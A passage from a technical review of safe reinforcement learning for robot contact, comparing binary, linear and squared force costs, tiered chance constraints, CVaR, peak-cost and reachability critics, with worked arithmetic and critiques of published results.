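| Episodes with a reading above 60 N | 20% | 56% | 88% | 6% |
| Median peak force | 105.4 N | 6.8 N | 8.4 N | 20.7 N |

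π0.5 has a lower mean force than ACT but exceeds 60 N more often. As costs over a 300-step episode, these results come to an average of 13.8 violations and a raw-force total of 11,600 N for ACT, and 15.3 violations and 9,900 N for π0.5. Only ACT would meet a binary budget of 14.5, and only π0.5 would meet a raw-force budget of 10,500 N.

If the standard deviations describe individual readings, a squared-force cost would make π0.5 nearly five times as bad as ACT. The mean of the squared force equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, which comes to about 10,400 N² for ACT and 50,300 N² for π0.5. π0.5's forces are lower on average but much more spread out. ACT does better under the binary and squared costs, though by very different margins, and π0.5 does better under the raw-force cost.

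The last two rows of the table cannot both describe the peak force of each episode. A median peak of 8.4 N for π0.5 would mean that at most half of its episodes passed 60 N, but the row above gives 88%. Diffusion Policy has the same problem. ACT has the opposite one, since a median peak of 105.4 N would put at least half of its episodes above 60 N, but the table gives 20%. Neither row is safe to rely on until someone resolves the difference, which also affects the paper's headline claim that the median peak fell sharply.

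The improvement from ACT to PAC-ACT does not depend on those rows. The share of force readings above 60 N fell from 4.6% to 0.1%, and the maximum fell from 8,452.5 N to 120.9 N, which is still twice the 60 N limit. Success rose from 60% to 100%. ACT's maximum occurred when it drove the probe into the rigid table after reaching an unfamiliar position. A force that large may reflect the simulator's stiff contacts more than what a real arm could do.

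It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the force penalty. Reinforcement learning also taught the robot to recover from unfamiliar positions, which would prevent some collisions even without a force penalty. The reward also penalized jerky movement and wasted time. Pang and colleagues trained a version rewarded only for success, but they report its success rate and path without any force measurements.

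It is also unclear whether PAC-ACT's penalty is graded. Pang and colleagues write only that it is "triggered" when the total contact force exceeds the safety range, which could mean the same deduction for every reading over the limit or one that grows with the force. If the deduction is always the same, PAC-ACT would be evidence that a binary penalty can remove extreme forces. Otherwise, it would be another example of a graded penalty, like *FORGE*. Either way, the penalty is a fixed term in the reward and has no budget.

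### Excess force under a budget

*Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) is an exception to the reliance on fixed penalties. The baselines for its own planning method are Constrained Policy Optimization, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which adjusts a multiplier as PID-Lagrangian does. All three are trained to maximise task reward under a budget on the total excess force of an episode, so each combines a graded cost with a real constraint.

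The unit of force also affects how large a penalty FOCOPS can apply. Its multiplier is at most 2, so the maximum penalty for a step 200 N over the limit would be 400 if the cost is in newtons, but only 0.4 if it is in kilonewtons. The PID baseline has proportional and derivative gains of zero, so its results cannot be used to tell whether the damping that Stooke and colleagues proposed helps with a noisy force cost.

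Since all three baselines share the same excess-force cost, they allow a comparison between algorithms but not between kinds of cost.

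## When does one severe impact cost no more than many light ones?

Since no experiment compares binary and graded costs on contact force, arithmetic has to show which trades between hard and light contacts each one allows. Both belong to one family. Let $E=F-F_0$ be the excess, the force above the threshold. The cost of a step is

$$c_\alpha=\begin{cases}E^{\alpha} & E>0\\[2pt] 0 & E\le 0\end{cases}$$

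where the power $\alpha$ determines how steeply the cost rises. With $\alpha=0$, every violation costs 1, which is the binary cost. With $\alpha=1$ this is the excess-force cost, and with $\alpha=2$ its square.

One step at a large excess $E$ costs as much as $n$ steps at a smaller excess $e$, where

$$n=\left(\frac{E}{e}\right)^{\alpha}$$

One severe step therefore costs no more than the light steps combined when there are at least $n$ light steps. If the severe step has a force of 200 N and each light step 10 N, $n$ is 1 for the binary cost, about 4.5 for the square-root cost, 20 for the linear cost and 400 for the squared cost.

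In the earlier example with a 50 N threshold, episode A had a press 10 N over the threshold for 20 steps, and episode B had a blow 200 N over it for one step. The last column of the table assumes a budget that allows one such press in 20 episodes if the robot otherwise stays under the threshold.

| Cost | $\alpha$ | Press (A) | Blow (B) | Blows that the same budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 20 | 1 | One per episode |
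| Square root | 0.5 | 63 | 14 | One in 4.5 episodes |
| Linear | 1 | 200 | 200 | One in 20 episodes |
| Squared | 2 | 2,000 | 40,000 | One in 400 episodes |
| Linear, clipped at 100 N | n/a | 200 | 100 | One in 10 episodes |

So a linear graded cost lets a robot trade many light contacts for one severe impact. A binary cost makes this trade much easier, because one severe step costs the same as one light step. If the designer counted each contact once, instead of each step, the press and the blow would both have a binary cost of 1. Clipping moves a linear cost partway back towards a binary one. No power rules out the trade altogether. Even at $\alpha=5$, the blow has a finite cost, equal to that of 3.2 million light steps.

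### What each cost rewards

Suppose the arm has to send a 10 kg crate onto a conveyor at 1 m/s, and friction holds the crate back with 50 N. Only force above 50 N speeds the crate up, so the arm has to exceed the threshold to do the task. The press and the blow both work, because each adds the required 10 N·s of momentum. The press applies a net 10 N for one second, and the blow applies a net 200 N for a twentieth of a second.

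The binary cost of the blow is one-twentieth that of the press, and the blow also finishes sooner, so the robot learns to strike the crate. The linear cost is the same for both, because the sum of the excess forces, multiplied by the step duration, is the excess impulse, which the task fixes. The robot's choice then depends on the reward, and a reward for speed favours the blow. Only the squared cost makes the robot prefer the press.

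More generally, a push at excess $E$ must last for a time proportional to $1/E$ to deliver a fixed impulse, so its total cost is proportional to $E^{\alpha-1}$. Pushing harder therefore lowers the total cost when $\alpha$ is below 1 and raises it when $\alpha$ is above 1.

The turning point is different for other tasks. If the arm must push the same crate half a metre from rest, an excess of 10 N takes one second, or 20 steps, and an excess of 160 N takes a quarter of a second, or 5 steps. The hard push still has the lower binary cost, 5 against 20, but the gentle push now has the lower linear cost, 200 against 800. The square-root cost is 63 for both, so the turning point is at $\alpha=0.5$, because the time falls only with the square root of the excess.

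A linear cost with a budget on the average can lead a robot to risk a rare but very hard strike. Imagine a robot that carries parts past a person. On a slow route, its elbow rubs against a shelf for ten steps of every episode, at 1 N over the force limit. On a fast route, it touches nothing in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one it hits the person for one step at 1,000 N over the limit. Both routes average 10 N of excess per episode, so a budget of 10 N allows both, and training favors the fast route because it earns more reward.

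A binary budget of 10 steps is even more lenient. The slow route uses all of it and the fast route uses only 0.01 steps, so the robot could hit the person in every episode and stay well within budget. Under a squared cost with a budget of 10 N², the slow route just passes, while the fast route has a cost of 10,000 N², 1,000 times the budget. The squared budget would still allow one such strike in 100,000 episodes because it limits an average, and a high exponent makes that average noisier.

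### Which powers do robots train on?

Published systems have used all four powers, usually in a penalty rather than under a budget. *GentleHumanoid* (2025), which trains a humanoid's upper body to yield during contact with people and objects, uses $\alpha=0$. It subtracts a fixed penalty when the force exceeds the safe limit by more than 10 N, a tolerance meant to keep the robot from becoming too cautious. With a limit of 50 N, the press at 60 N would not be penalized, and forces of 61 N and 250 N would receive the same penalty. Other reward terms also train the robot to follow a reference force. Tomilin and colleagues use different powers within one benchmark. The cost is binary when a forbidden limb touches the ground, but the cost of rising above a height limit grows with the height.

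In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot with 3D-printed plastic shells, to climb, leap and crawl over obstacles. The real robot climbed a 40 cm step, about one and a half times its height, in 85% of trials. Hard landings can break the shells, so the training sets a limit on the force on each foot, and the cost grows with the square root of any excess. The cost of a knee or body collision is binary, 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

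The training method, *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), turns each violation into a chance that the episode ends, in which case the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. For the foot force, this chance is the violation divided by a running average of the largest violation in recent batches, up to a maximum of 1. Chane-Sane and colleagues first take the square root of every violation, which they found made training "less sensitive to extreme values".

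The table shows how much of the later reward would remain after the press and after the blow, ignoring ordinary discounting. For example, if the largest recent excess is 200 N and the square root is not used, each of the press's 20 steps has a 5% chance of ending the episode, so $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the later reward remains.

| Largest recent excess | Violation used | Left after the press (A) | Left after the blow (B) |
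|---|---|---|---|
| 200 N | Excess | 36% | 0% |
| 200 N | Square root | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1,000 N | Excess | 82% | 80% |
| 1,000 N | Square root | 12% | 55% |

If landings of 1,000 N set the scale, a penalty proportional to the excess force is very small for the press, and the robot has little reason to correct ordinary violations. The square root restores that penalty, but it also penalizes the blow much less than the press. Chane-Sane and colleagues chose the square root to make training work and do not argue that harm grows with the square root of force. Their formal constraint limits only the probability of a violation, regardless of its size.

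*FORGE*, the method for assembling parts, and *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* both use the linear penalty. The reflex study averages the force over the interval between two policy decisions and then subtracts the threshold. The order matters for short impacts. If a 250 N spike lasts 5 ms of a 50 ms interval, the average is 25 N, which is below a 50 N threshold, so there is no excess. Subtracting the threshold at every instant and then averaging would give an average excess of 20 N.

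The planner in *TACTIC*, Madan and colleagues' whole-arm controller, squares the amount by which the predicted force on each sensor pad exceeds the safe limit. Squaring favors plans that spread a load over several pads. Before averaging over the pads, the cost of 40 N of excess is 1,600 on one pad but 400 if four pads share it equally, whereas a linear cost would be 40 in both cases.

One of the planner's two force terms averages over the pads already in contact, so a single overloaded pad counts a tenth as much against the task goals when nine others are touching something lightly as it does when it is the only pad in contact. The other term, for predicted forces, always averages over all 22 pads, so a pad's weight doesn't depend on how many others are in contact.

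Although the planner uses $\alpha=2$, Madan and colleagues evaluate it with $\alpha=0$, by counting the time steps with an unsafe force. In a simulated maze, *TACTIC* averaged 39 such steps, compared with 82 for DreamerV3, a method that trains a policy inside a learned model of its environment. When rolling a life-size manikin onto its side, it averaged 104, compared with 141 for a human operator. However, it succeeded in only 12 of 20 trials, while the operator succeeded in all 20. These counts can't show whether squaring reduced the hardest contacts, which is its purpose.

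The threshold also affects how many steps of the press equal one step of the blow. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* starts its squared penalty at a chosen margin below the force limit. With a 50 N limit and a 10% margin, the penalty would start at 45 N, putting the press 15 N over and the blow 205 N over. One step of the blow would then be penalized as much as 187 steps of the press, compared with 400 if the penalty started at the limit and 17 if it started at zero force.

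### When is a violation just a violation?

If any contact at all is unacceptable, as it may be for a mobile robot in a warehouse, the budget can be set to exactly zero. A binary cost then allows the same policies as every other cost in the family, whatever the power, because each cost is zero for a robot that never violates the limit and positive for one that sometimes does.

The power matters when training doesn't eliminate violations, because it then influences which ones remain. He and colleagues found that Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian both left some violations. The binary cost is the better choice if the designer wants to specify how often a violation may happen, since a small binary budget limits the share of episodes that contain one. It also suits a robot whose possible contacts are all about equally harmful, for example because the robot is light and slow.

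Breakage gives a better argument for counting. A cracked cup cannot crack much further, so exceeding its breaking point by 200 N does no more harm than exceeding it by 10 N. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained robots to pick up and push tofu, which is irreversibly damaged by too much stress. They added a stress penalty to the reward, and stress fell by 36.5% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. If only breakage matters, that reduction could save every piece of tofu or none, depending on the breaking point.

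This argument requires a cost of 1 per broken object instead of the usual 1 per step, because a press that stays past the breaking point for 20 steps breaks only one cup. With a cost per step, the robot would have a reason to break the cup quickly.

The designer also has to know the breaking point. Brouwer and colleagues set their force limits by rounding up the average force from their breakage trials with a cup and a box. At least one of those trials must have caused substantial damage at or below the average, so a robot that stays within the limits could still break something.

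Uncertainty about the breaking point is a reason to grade the cost. Suppose that cups break at forces spread evenly between 20 N and 40 N. A peak of 25 N breaks a quarter of them, a peak of 35 N breaks three quarters, and anything above 40 N breaks them all. Each cup either breaks or survives, but the expected number of broken cups rises linearly with peak force and then levels off. A cost that rises linearly from 20 N and stops rising at 40 N has the same shape. The binary cost fits only if the breaking points lie close together, or if nearly all the robot's violations are far above them.

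### When does harm grow faster than force?

For injuries to people, there are physical reasons to use a power above 1. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, review the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. The specification models body tissue as a spring. A spring of stiffness $k$ under a force $F$ stores the energy

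$$U=\frac{F^2}{2k}$$

so doubling the force quadruples the energy that the tissue has to absorb. With a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, a force of 60 N stores 0.036 J and a force of 250 N stores 0.625 J, about 17 times as much.

If harm follows this energy, $\alpha=2$ is about right, with two corrections. First, the energy depends on the whole force, not just the excess, so squaring the excess overstates the ratio of the blow to the press as 400 to 1 instead of 17 to 1. To count only energy above the level at the threshold, the designer could use $F^2-F_0^2$, which gives 55 to 1. Second, tissue under a steady press stores its energy once and holds it, so adding up the squared force over 20 steps counts the same energy 20 times. A cost based on energy should use the peak of each contact.

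Measuring the force also captures circumstances that a count would miss, such as whether the body part is free to move. In Zanella and colleagues' model, a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg that hits a free 1 kg body part at 1 m/s transfers 0.375 J to the tissue. If a table pins the body part in place, the robot transfers 1.5 J and the peak force doubles. A binary cost is the same for both if both forces exceed the threshold.

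Head injuries suggest an even steeper power. *Investigation of Head Kinematics and Brain Strain Response During Soccer Heading* uses the head injury criterion, a common measure of how likely an impact is to injure the head:

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1,t_2}\ (t_2-t_1)\,\bar a^{\,2.5}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average acceleration between $t_1$ and $t_2$, in multiples of gravity, and the maximum is over intervals of at most 15 ms. If an impact produces the same change of speed in 1 ms instead of 10 ms, the acceleration is ten times as high and the criterion about 32 times as high. A linear cost on force would be the same for both impacts, apart from the effect of the threshold. However, the criterion measures only the worst few milliseconds, not a whole episode, so it supports a steep power for each impact but not a sum of such powers over every step.

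A sum of powers does make sense for wear. Highway engineers have long used the rule of thumb that damage to a road rises with the fourth power of the load on an axle, so one 10-tonne axle does as much damage as 10,000 one-tonne axles. Later work found exponents from about 1, on roads that can carry far heavier loads, to about 9, on roads that can barely carry the load. A robot's gripper or gearbox may behave similarly. If so, a designer would have to measure the exponent for that part and the range of forces on it.

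The evidence for bruising is weaker. *Susceptibility of Impact Damage to Whole Apples* measures how easily an apple bruises by dividing the bruise's volume by the impact's energy. In the spring model, energy grows with the square of the peak force, so a constant ratio would mean $\alpha=2$. But the study does not establish that the ratio is constant.

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 support a differently shaped cost function. They come from tests of when pain begins under slow, sustained pressure, including measurements at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. The specification allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limit for the back of the hand as 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that.

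These limits permit the 250 N blow to the back of the hand but not a 150 N press lasting a full second. With a single threshold of 140 N, a squared cost is higher for the blow (12,100) than for the press (2,000). The linear cost puts them in the right order, with 110 for the blow and 200 for the press, as does the binary cost, with 1 and 20. Steep powers are therefore not always more protective for contact with people. If the concern is pain in the hand, two binary costs with separate thresholds for brief and sustained contact would match the specification better than any single power.

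Pain limits also don't show how much worse a force becomes once it exceeds them. Forces of 300 N and 3,000 N both exceed the limit for the hand, but few people would call them equally bad. Harm also depends on contact area, because tissue responds to pressure. Zanella and colleagues note that the force limits usually assume an area of no more than 1 cm², and that doubling the area doubles the force a person can tolerate. An exponent chosen for a robot's flat, padded forearm would therefore be too lenient for the corner of a tool.

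### Safety scores that ignore severity

Researchers often compare algorithms by cost rate, a measure recommended by Ray and colleagues that divides the total cost of training by the number of steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that measures based on total cost treat "infrequent severe cost events as equal to frequent mild ones". A binary cost per step understates severe events even more, because one severe step counts the same as one mild step, so frequent mild events look far worse than infrequent severe ones.

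Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each batch, as a share of the episode's length, and averaging the worst tenth of batches. They tested this measure on a task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle, with a cost of 1 for every step inside. At the hardest level, Constrained Policy Optimization and WCSAC, which limits the average of the worst outcomes, had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, the new measure was 0.20 for Constrained Policy Optimization and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's violations lasted much longer. Once trained, WCSAC had the lower average cost, at 0.01 compared with 8.28 for Constrained Policy Optimization, which exceeded the limit of 5.

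The criticism of cost rates is sound, but the new measure equates severity with duration. The 20-step press would score 20 times as high as the 250 N blow. Similarly, at the three harder levels in the paper's experiments, the agent trained with a Lagrangian version of TRPO, another standard policy-update method, ignored the constraint and drove straight through the forbidden region to the centre. Its average cost was about 9, well over the limit. Yet it had the lowest late score of the five algorithms at all three levels, because the direct route keeps the run of unsafe steps short. Eckel and colleagues point out that the cost curve reveals the problem when read alongside their measure.

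In their paper on ADRC Lagrangian methods, Zhang and colleagues report the share of episodes that exceed the budget and a "violation magnitude", the average amount by which those episodes exceed it. They describe this magnitude as the severity of the violations. With a binary cost and a budget of 5, the press would have a magnitude of 15, and the 250 N blow would not count as a violation.

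## Which constraints limit severe impacts directly?

An exponent sets how many light contacts count as much as one severe contact. Other constraints limit severe contacts separately, and the simplest uses only binary costs.

### A graded cost is a stack of binary costs

Take a force limit of 50 N and place a binary cost at every whole newton from 50 N upwards. A contact at 60 N exceeds the thresholds at 50, 51 and so on up to 59 N, so ten of these costs are 1, which matches the excess of 10 N. At 250 N, 200 of them are 1. With infinitely fine spacing the match is exact:

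$$\max(0,\,F-F_0)=\int_{F_0}^{\infty}\mathbf 1[F>u]\,du$$

Here $\mathbf 1[F>u]$ is 1 when the force is above $u$ and 0 otherwise. Every threshold in the sum has the same weight, so raising the force from 1,000 N to 1,010 N adds as much cost as raising it from 50 N to 60 N. A squared cost weights the threshold at $u$ by $2(u-F_0)$, so higher thresholds have more weight.

Now let $F$ be the highest force in an episode. Averaging both sides over episodes gives

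$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,F-F_0)\big]=\int_{F_0}^{\infty}P(F>u)\,du$$

A budget on the average excess force doesn't directly limit severe impacts, because a policy can keep the same average with fewer mild violations and more extreme ones. To prevent that, the designer can limit the probability of exceeding each of a few chosen forces.

### Separate budgets at rising thresholds

Suppose the designer allows the peak force to exceed 50 N in 5% of episodes, 150 N in 0.5% and 500 N in 0.01%. Each threshold gets its own binary cost, which is 1 at the first step where the force exceeds the threshold and 0 at every other step, so its expected total is the share of episodes in which the force exceeds that threshold. The cost critic then needs an input showing which thresholds have already been exceeded in the episode. The table compares these three limits with a budget of 10 N on the total excess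 force, assuming the robot has no other violations.

| Contact | Allowed by the 10 N budget | Allowed by the three budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Press at 60 N for 20 steps | 1 episode in 20 | 1 episode in 20 |
| Blow at 250 N for one step | 1 episode in 20 | 1 episode in 200 |
| Strike at 1,050 N for one step | 1 episode in 100 | 1 episode in 10,000 |

With separate budgets, a robot that stops pressing is still not allowed to strike more often. The designer also doesn't have to choose an exponent, because a Lagrangian method adjusts one multiplier for each budget. If the three multipliers settled at 0.2, 3 and 50, the press would have a penalty of 0.2, the blow 3.2 and the strike 53.2. The result is a graded penalty that rises in steps, with the height of each step determined by the budgets.

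The three budgets also limit the average excess if the force has a known maximum. With a maximum of 1,050 N, the highest force in an episode exceeds 50 N by at most $100\times0.05+350\times0.005+550\times0.0001=6.8$ N on average.

The tiered cost is flat between thresholds, so forces of 151 N and 499 N count the same. A robot that always hits at 400 N would get little signal to hit less hard, a problem any binary cost has far above its threshold. More thresholds would help, as would a small excess-force penalty in the reward. Kim and colleagues trained walking robots with eleven constraints, so using many at once is not an obstacle in itself. But the case for tiers is based on this arithmetic rather than on an experiment with contact forces.

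### The rarest tier is the hardest to check

A policy that exactly meets the 0.01% budget exceeds 500 N in one of every 10,000 episodes on average, so 99% of 100-episode batches contain no such impact. The multiplier therefore falls slightly after most batches and jumps after a few, as it does with any rare violation. A batch with one impact above 500 N raises the multiplier 99 times as much as a batch with none lowers it.

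Checking the finished policy takes even longer. If its true strike rate were twice the 0.01% budget, 10,000 test episodes would still contain no strike 13% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is within budget requires about 30,000 episodes without a strike. On a real robot with 25-second episodes, that is almost nine days of continuous running.

A simulator can run 30,000 episodes much faster. *CaT*, for example, trained on 4,096 simulated robots at once, and that many robots could finish the episodes in eight rounds. However, a simulator is least reliable for the highest forces, because they depend strongly on its model of stiff contact.

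The lower tiers can limit severe impacts slightly. Any strike above 500 N also exceeds 150 N, so the middle budget already caps strikes above 500 N at 0.5% of episodes. Tightening the middle budget to 0.01% would require forbidding almost all contacts above 150 N.

### Limits on the worst share of episodes

Each of these tiers is a chance constraint, a limit on the probability that some quantity passes a threshold. The idea goes back to Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-constrained programming* (1959). A chance constraint on an episode's total cost is also called a value-at-risk constraint. The 95% value at risk is the cost that only the worst 5% of episodes exceed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a training method for this constraint and reports that no other method it tested satisfied the constraint reliably in every environment.

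A chance constraint ignores how far the worst episodes go beyond the threshold. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes this into account by averaging the cost over the worst share of episodes. The usual reference is Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, from 2000. For an episode cost $C$ and a level $\alpha$ of 0.95, it is the mean of the worst 5%:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_u\Big\{u+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-u)\big]\Big\}$$

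The term inside the expectation is the excess-force formula applied to a whole episode. Minimising over $u$ sets this threshold to the value at risk.

The fast and slow routes past a person in the earlier example show the difference. The fast route has an excess of 1,000 N in 1% of episodes, and the slow route a total of 10 N in every episode.

| Measure | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 N | 10 N |
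| 95% value at risk | 0 N | 10 N |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 200 N | 10 N |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1,000 N | 10 N |

A value-at-risk constraint at 95% favours the fast route over the slow one because the severe episodes are too rare to affect the 95th percentile of cost. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the costs beyond that percentile, so it favours the slow route, as most people would.

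A CVaR limit has an advantage over a tighter budget on mean cost mainly when the task involves a lot of light contact that the designer wants to permit. No cost is negative, so CVaR at 95% is at most 20 times the mean, and a mean budget of 10 N already keeps it at or below 200 N. A CVaR limit of 50 N and a mean budget of 2.5 N would both allow the 1,000 N episodes at a rate of 0.25%, but the mean budget would also reject the slow route, which the CVaR limit accepts.

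The choice of $C$ matters as much as the choice of constraint. If $C$ is the total excess force, the press and the blow still tie at 200 N, because CVaR averages over the worst episodes, not the worst moments within them. Setting $C$ to the highest force in the episode would separate them. If $C$ is 1 when an episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and fewer than 5% of episodes contain one, CVaR is 20 times the share of episodes with a violation and does not measure severity.

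Estimating a tail also takes many episodes, since a batch of 100 has only five in its worst 5%. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, a 2025 paper on robot arms, uses an ordinary CMDP instead, citing the difficulty of implementing critics that predict a whole distribution and of tuning the risk settings.

### Tail constraints on a mobile robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot trained to drive between eight cylinders under a CVaR limit. The training method, VIA, builds on theory that the paper traces to Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018). Each step closer than 0.5 m to an obstacle has a cost of 1, and a distance of 0.4 m counts as a collision and ends the episode. The CVaR limit requires the mean cost of the worst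 10% of episodes to be no more than 10.

VIA keeps a running estimate $u$ of the 90th percentile of episode cost. It raises $u$ when more than 10% of recent episodes cost at least $u$ and lowers it when fewer do. The cost critic predicts a range of possible future costs, and the policy update penalizes the mean of the predictions above the episode's remaining allowance. The table compares VIA with four other constrained methods in simulation.

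| Method | What it limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Mean | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | Mean | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | Tail | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | Tail | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | Tail | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

VIA did best, but the other two tail methods had more collisions than RCPO, which limits only the mean. CVaR-CPO had more than an unconstrained baseline, at 15%. The quality of the algorithm evidently mattered more than whether it limited the mean or the tail.

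A test within VIA is more informative. Limiting the average cost of the worst 90% of episodes, which is close to limiting the average over all episodes, led to collisions in 12% of episodes. Limiting the worst 50% gave 10%, and limiting the worst 10% gave 1.7%. He, Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the focus on the tail. However, they kept the limit at 10 throughout, which is stricter when applied to a worse group of episodes, so the robot may just have become more careful overall.

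VIA also differs from CVaR in that its multiplier depends on the mean cost plus $u$, which can be far below the true tail average. If 1% of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have none, that sum is 1, while the mean of the worst 10% is 10. The multiplier would stay low in the kind of case a tail constraint is meant to handle, although the policy update would still use the critic's high predictions.

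In 500 trials on a real robot, the success rate was 90% and the collision rate rose to 8%. The cost is binary at each step, so the tail of the cost distribution consists of episodes in which the robot spends a long time near obstacles, and the results don't measure how hard it hits them.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) comes closer to limiting severity by putting a CVaR constraint on a robot's speed, although the environment's safety score still counts violations. For navigation, the only quantity it can constrain is either 0 or 1. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* suggests using chance and risk-aware limits to reduce rare, damaging force spikes, which would limit severe impacts more directly.

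### A limit on the largest force

A constraint can also limit the largest cost in an episode instead of the sum. In the three running examples, the largest excess is 10 N for the press, 200 N for the blow and 0 N for the lean. Duration has no effect on this measure, so the blow is worst however long the press lasts.

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this constraint. An ordinary cost critic adds the present cost to the discounted future cost. Theirs takes the larger of the two:

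$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With $\gamma=1$ and predictable movements, $V$ is the largest cost still to come. With $\gamma=0.99$, the forecast of a 200 N excess fades with distance and is only 73 N a hundred steps beforehand, so late impacts again count for less.

The formula also takes an expectation, so a severe impact can satisfy the constraint if it is unlikely enough. Suppose the next step has a 1% chance of a 1,000 N excess and is otherwise harmless. With $\gamma=1$, the critic's value is 10 N, the same as for a certain excess of 10 N. Limiting the largest cost therefore removes the trade between force and duration, but not between force and probability. The strict version of the constraint, that no reachable state may exceed the limit, would remove both. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the expected version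 because the strict one is hard to evaluate and can be pessimistic. The two are equivalent only when outcomes are deterministic.

### Why a multiplier can miss the best policy

For an ordinary CMDP, the best Lagrangian value equals the reward of the best constrained policy under mild conditions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that this equality can fail when the constraint is on the largest cost. In their example, the robot can stop at any step, for a final reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected largest cost may be at most 0.4.

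If the robot stops with probability $p$ at each step, its expected largest cost is $(1-p)/2$, so $p$ must be at least 0.2. The best permitted policy uses exactly 0.2 and earns 25.7. No multiplier selects it. Below a multiplier of 152, the best choice is to carry on forever, which earns 80 and breaks the limit. Above 152, it is to stop at once, which is safe but earns 4. The Lagrangian value at the switch is 64.8, well above what any permitted policy of this kind can earn. (The published proof has a sign error and gives the multiplier as −152, but correcting it leaves the gap unchanged.)

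During training, the multiplier could swing back and forth across this switch, making the policy swing too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid this with a rule that compares the constraint overrun with a scaled-down measure of reward. The next policy update targets safety if the overrun is larger, and the task otherwise.

They tested it on a simulated running robot whose cost was the amount by which its largest joint torque exceeded 0.5, with a limit of 0.1 on the peak cost. After training with randomly altered gravity, the method kept the robot within the limit under new gravity settings and earned the most reward of the four methods tested. However, the cost measures the robot's own joint torque rather than its impacts with other things.

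### Reachability for vision-language-action models

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a similar critic to train vision-language-action models. The method comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can remain safe. Each camera image gets a margin $\ell$, which is positive when the scene is safe and negative during a violation. The critic $Q$ learns the worst margin to come from the target

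$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell+\gamma\min\{\ell,\ Q(s',a')\}$$

where $a'$ is the next action. For a force limit of 50 N, a designer could use $\ell=50-F$, and the worst margins would be −10 for the press and −200 for the blow.

Where the critic predicts that the robot can remain safe, the policy trains on task reward alone. Elsewhere, it trains only to raise $Q$. Since a higher $Q$ means a less severe worst moment, training favors actions that reduce the severity of a violation even when the robot can no longer avoid it.

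Tayal and Nambi base their safety margin on images rather than force. A vision-language model rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. A simple statistical fit then turns the weighted ratings into a margin, using one safe-or-unsafe label per episode. They also trained a version with the same critic and switching rule but a binary margin, 1 when safe and −5 on collision. In the table, success means reaching the goal without any violation.

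| Task | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | Binary margin: success | Binary margin: cost | Graded margin: success | Graded margin: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 22% | 2.66 | n/a | n/a | 32% | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 34% | 14.6 | 31% | 2.80 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 59% | 1.82 | 65% | 1.60 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 8.98 | 60% | 7.14 | 49% | 5.50 |
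| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 13.4 | 25% | 1.20 | 45% | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report that *ShieldVLA* cut cumulative cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, the constrained method based on violation counts. Averaging the reductions in the table gives 47%, while comparing total costs gives 55%.

The reduction doesn't seem to come from grading the margin. On the four tasks tested with both versions, the binary margin lowered cost by an average of 51% and the graded margin by 47%. Grading did help the robot finish its task, with an average success rate of 54%, compared with 45% for the binary margin. Tayal and Nambi explain that a binary margin contains no information away from the collision boundary, so the critic classifies too many states as unsafe and the robot stops pursuing the task. They say that the binary margin "collapses task performance" on three of the four tasks,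 but the difference on household navigation is three percentage points, and the binary version succeeded more often on fetching.

Tayal and Nambi tested the switching rule separately on the wheeled-robot task by keeping the graded critic but applying it as a Lagrangian penalty in every state. Success fell from 54% to 33%, and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

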